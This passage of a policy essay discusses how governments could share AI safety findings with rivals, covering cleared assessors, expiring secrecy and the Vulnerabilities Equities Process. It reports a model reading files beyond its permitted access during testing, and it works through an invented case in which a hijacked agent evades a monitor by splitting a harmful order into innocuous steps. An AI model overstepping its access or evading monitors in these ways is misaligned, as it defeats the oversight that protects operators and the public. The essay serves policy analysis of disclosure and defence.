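An AI safety institute could similarly offer to test a foreign developer's model on its secret biology questions, then return the score and a general description of what went wrong. This could help even developers in a rival country, if they trusted the institute with access to their model. But most countries gained more by joining INTELSAT than by competing with it, because the United States was years ahead in communications satellites. Even then, the Soviet Union and its allies created their own network, Intersputnik. Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones, so they have less reason to accept American terms.

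They would also have reason to suspect a hidden purpose. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted and that also became part of an international standard. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew its approval in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. A safety tool from a rival's intelligence agency would face the same distrust unless its users could inspect all of it, as cryptographers could with AES.

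### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres as assessors. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, which worked on the TrojAI backdoor programme. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

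Liu accepts that another review would take time and money. A more serious difficulty is that these centres depend on the government for income. They would be well placed to catch a technical mistake by the NSA, but less free to tell the public that officials had withheld a result for political reasons. Assessors' reports might follow the example of Anthropic's published description of an incident that an outside tester reported during the testing of Mythos 5.1, in which the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not meant to reach. Assessors with clearances could have a duty to release a similar account whenever a finding affected more than one developer.

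In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal body to make assessors less dependent on AI companies. It would accredit private auditors, pay them with voluntary fees from companies, and assign them to companies so that developers could not pick the most lenient auditor.

Both proposals would give people, mainly Americans, more reason to trust secret or private testing. Developers abroad would learn nothing new from an assessor who only confirmed that the NSA had applied its threshold correctly. They might gain more from a smaller part of Liu's plan, in which NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to frontier models. Another government could copy those criteria, even if its own companies did not qualify.

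### Secrets with an expiry date

A safety finding could be declassified on the day the army finishes repairing the affected system. Similarly, Google's Project Zero generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a security flaw before publishing the details. Once a finding is public, a rival's developers can use it on the same day as everyone else.

Some kinds of information lose less value than others when their release is delayed. In 1995 the United States released more than 860,000 early spy-satellite photographs, the newest 23 years old, and archaeologists and environmental scientists still use them. A method for supervising an AI agent would probably be worthless after 23 years and might be out of date after two, so the usual ten-year default for secrecy is too long. A six-month limit, with a written reason for each extension, would suit most AI findings better.

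Even a short time limit on secrecy can fail if extensions become routine, as they have for secrecy orders on inventions. Reviewers also need enough time and technical knowledge to decide what is still dangerous. An agency could let secrecy lapse automatically unless somebody extended it, but an overworked office might then release something harmful by accident.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

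When an American agency discovers an unknown flaw in software, it can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. The government chooses between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests of the various agencies. The process dates from the Obama administration, and the first Trump administration published its charter in November 2017.

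An agency reports the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object to the proposed handling. If they cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a review board that includes the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State. The board weighs four groups of considerations:

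- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage could result, and whether users would install a repair.
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** what the government could gain from the flaw, and whether it has another way to get the same thing.
- **Commerce:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
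- **International relations:** how other countries would react.

Short of disclosing a flaw, the board can also tell users how to protect themselves without describing it, limit the government's own use of it, or inform allies in secret. It reconsiders each withheld flaw every year. When a company repairs widely used software, users in rival countries usually get the repair too.

The government published the charter after the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools in 2016 (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). The Washington Times (2017) linked stolen government tools to large cyberattacks in the United States and abroad. One of these, WannaCry, disrupted hospitals in England in May 2017. A government that keeps a flaw secret therefore has to consider that others might steal it as well as discover it independently. The White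 House argued that publishing the charter would build confidence by showing who takes part and how they decide.

Critics found gaps in the charter. International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports Edward Snowden's objection that a dealer who sells a flaw to the government can use a non-disclosure agreement to keep it out of the process. Willis McDonald of Core Security complained that the review board has no members from private organisations, although companies and their customers bear much of the risk. No statute establishes the process, so a president could abolish it.

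Outsiders have little data to judge the results. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to its first public figures. Ten of them had come before the board in earlier years, which suggests that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision. The government did not reveal how many flaws it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it discloses.

### One invented finding

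Suppose an American army laboratory tests an AI agent that orders spare parts. A second model, the monitor, reads the agent's actions and blocks harmful ones. The laboratory finds that an attacker who has hijacked the agent can get a harmful order past the monitor by splitting it into dozens of innocent-looking steps. This works in 70% of trials on the army's monitor and in about half of trials on publicly available ones. Adding another monitor that reads a summary of the whole sequence cuts the success rate against the army's system to 10%.

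A board like the one for software flaws might see the case as follows.

| Consideration | Facts of the invented case | What they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Use at home | Hospitals and banks rely on similar monitors | Disclosure |
| Discovery by others | A 10% chance each month | Disclosure |
| Repair | The extra monitor works well, but the army needs three months to install it | A short delay |
| Intelligence value | The trick might work on a rival army's agents | Secrecy |
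| Companies | Firms that sell monitors would want an early warning | Disclosure |
| Other countries | Allied armies and hospitals have the same weakness | Disclosure, at least to allies |

There is a 73% chance that nobody else will find the trick during the three months the army needs. If the intelligence agencies wanted to keep it secret for two years, that chance would fall to 8%. Somebody else would probably know the trick for most of those two years, leaving American hospitals exposed to it.

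The board could release the finding in stages. On the first day, it would give the details to allied governments and, in confidence, to the main companies that sell monitors. It would also publicly advise everyone to add a monitor that reads whole sequences. A clever attacker might guess the weakness from this advice, but following it would fix most of the problem. After three months, the laboratory would publish an explanation and its results on public models. The 70% figure and the exact steps that defeated the army's monitor would stay classified until the army replaced that system.

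A developer in a rival state would therefore get the basic remedy at once and the explanation three months later. The rival's army would get them too and could use them to protect its own agents. If American intelligence were already using the trick to learn about an imminent attack, the board would have a good reason to wait longer. In this example, the board knows of a weakness at home and has only a possible intelligence use to weigh against it.

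An AI version of the process would need changes. The existing criteria cover how other governments would react, but they do not directly cover whether an accident at a foreign developer could harm the United States. The board should estimate that harm, using the earlier comparison of u × r × L with s. For this weakness, the estimate would strengthen the case for telling rivals. Flawed software usually has one maker who can repair it, but this weakness affects dozens of developers. The board could hardly tell all of them in confidence, so disclosure would soon amount to publication.

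The process would also have to cover more than flaws. Otherwise, the board would never see a new training method that made agents easier to supervise, even though other countries lose most from secrecy about training methods. Reviewing every result would overwhelm the board, so agencies could submit only those that apply beyond the system they tested. They would also have to submit results covered by agreements with AI companies, or a confidentiality clause would create the same loophole that Snowden found in the process for software.
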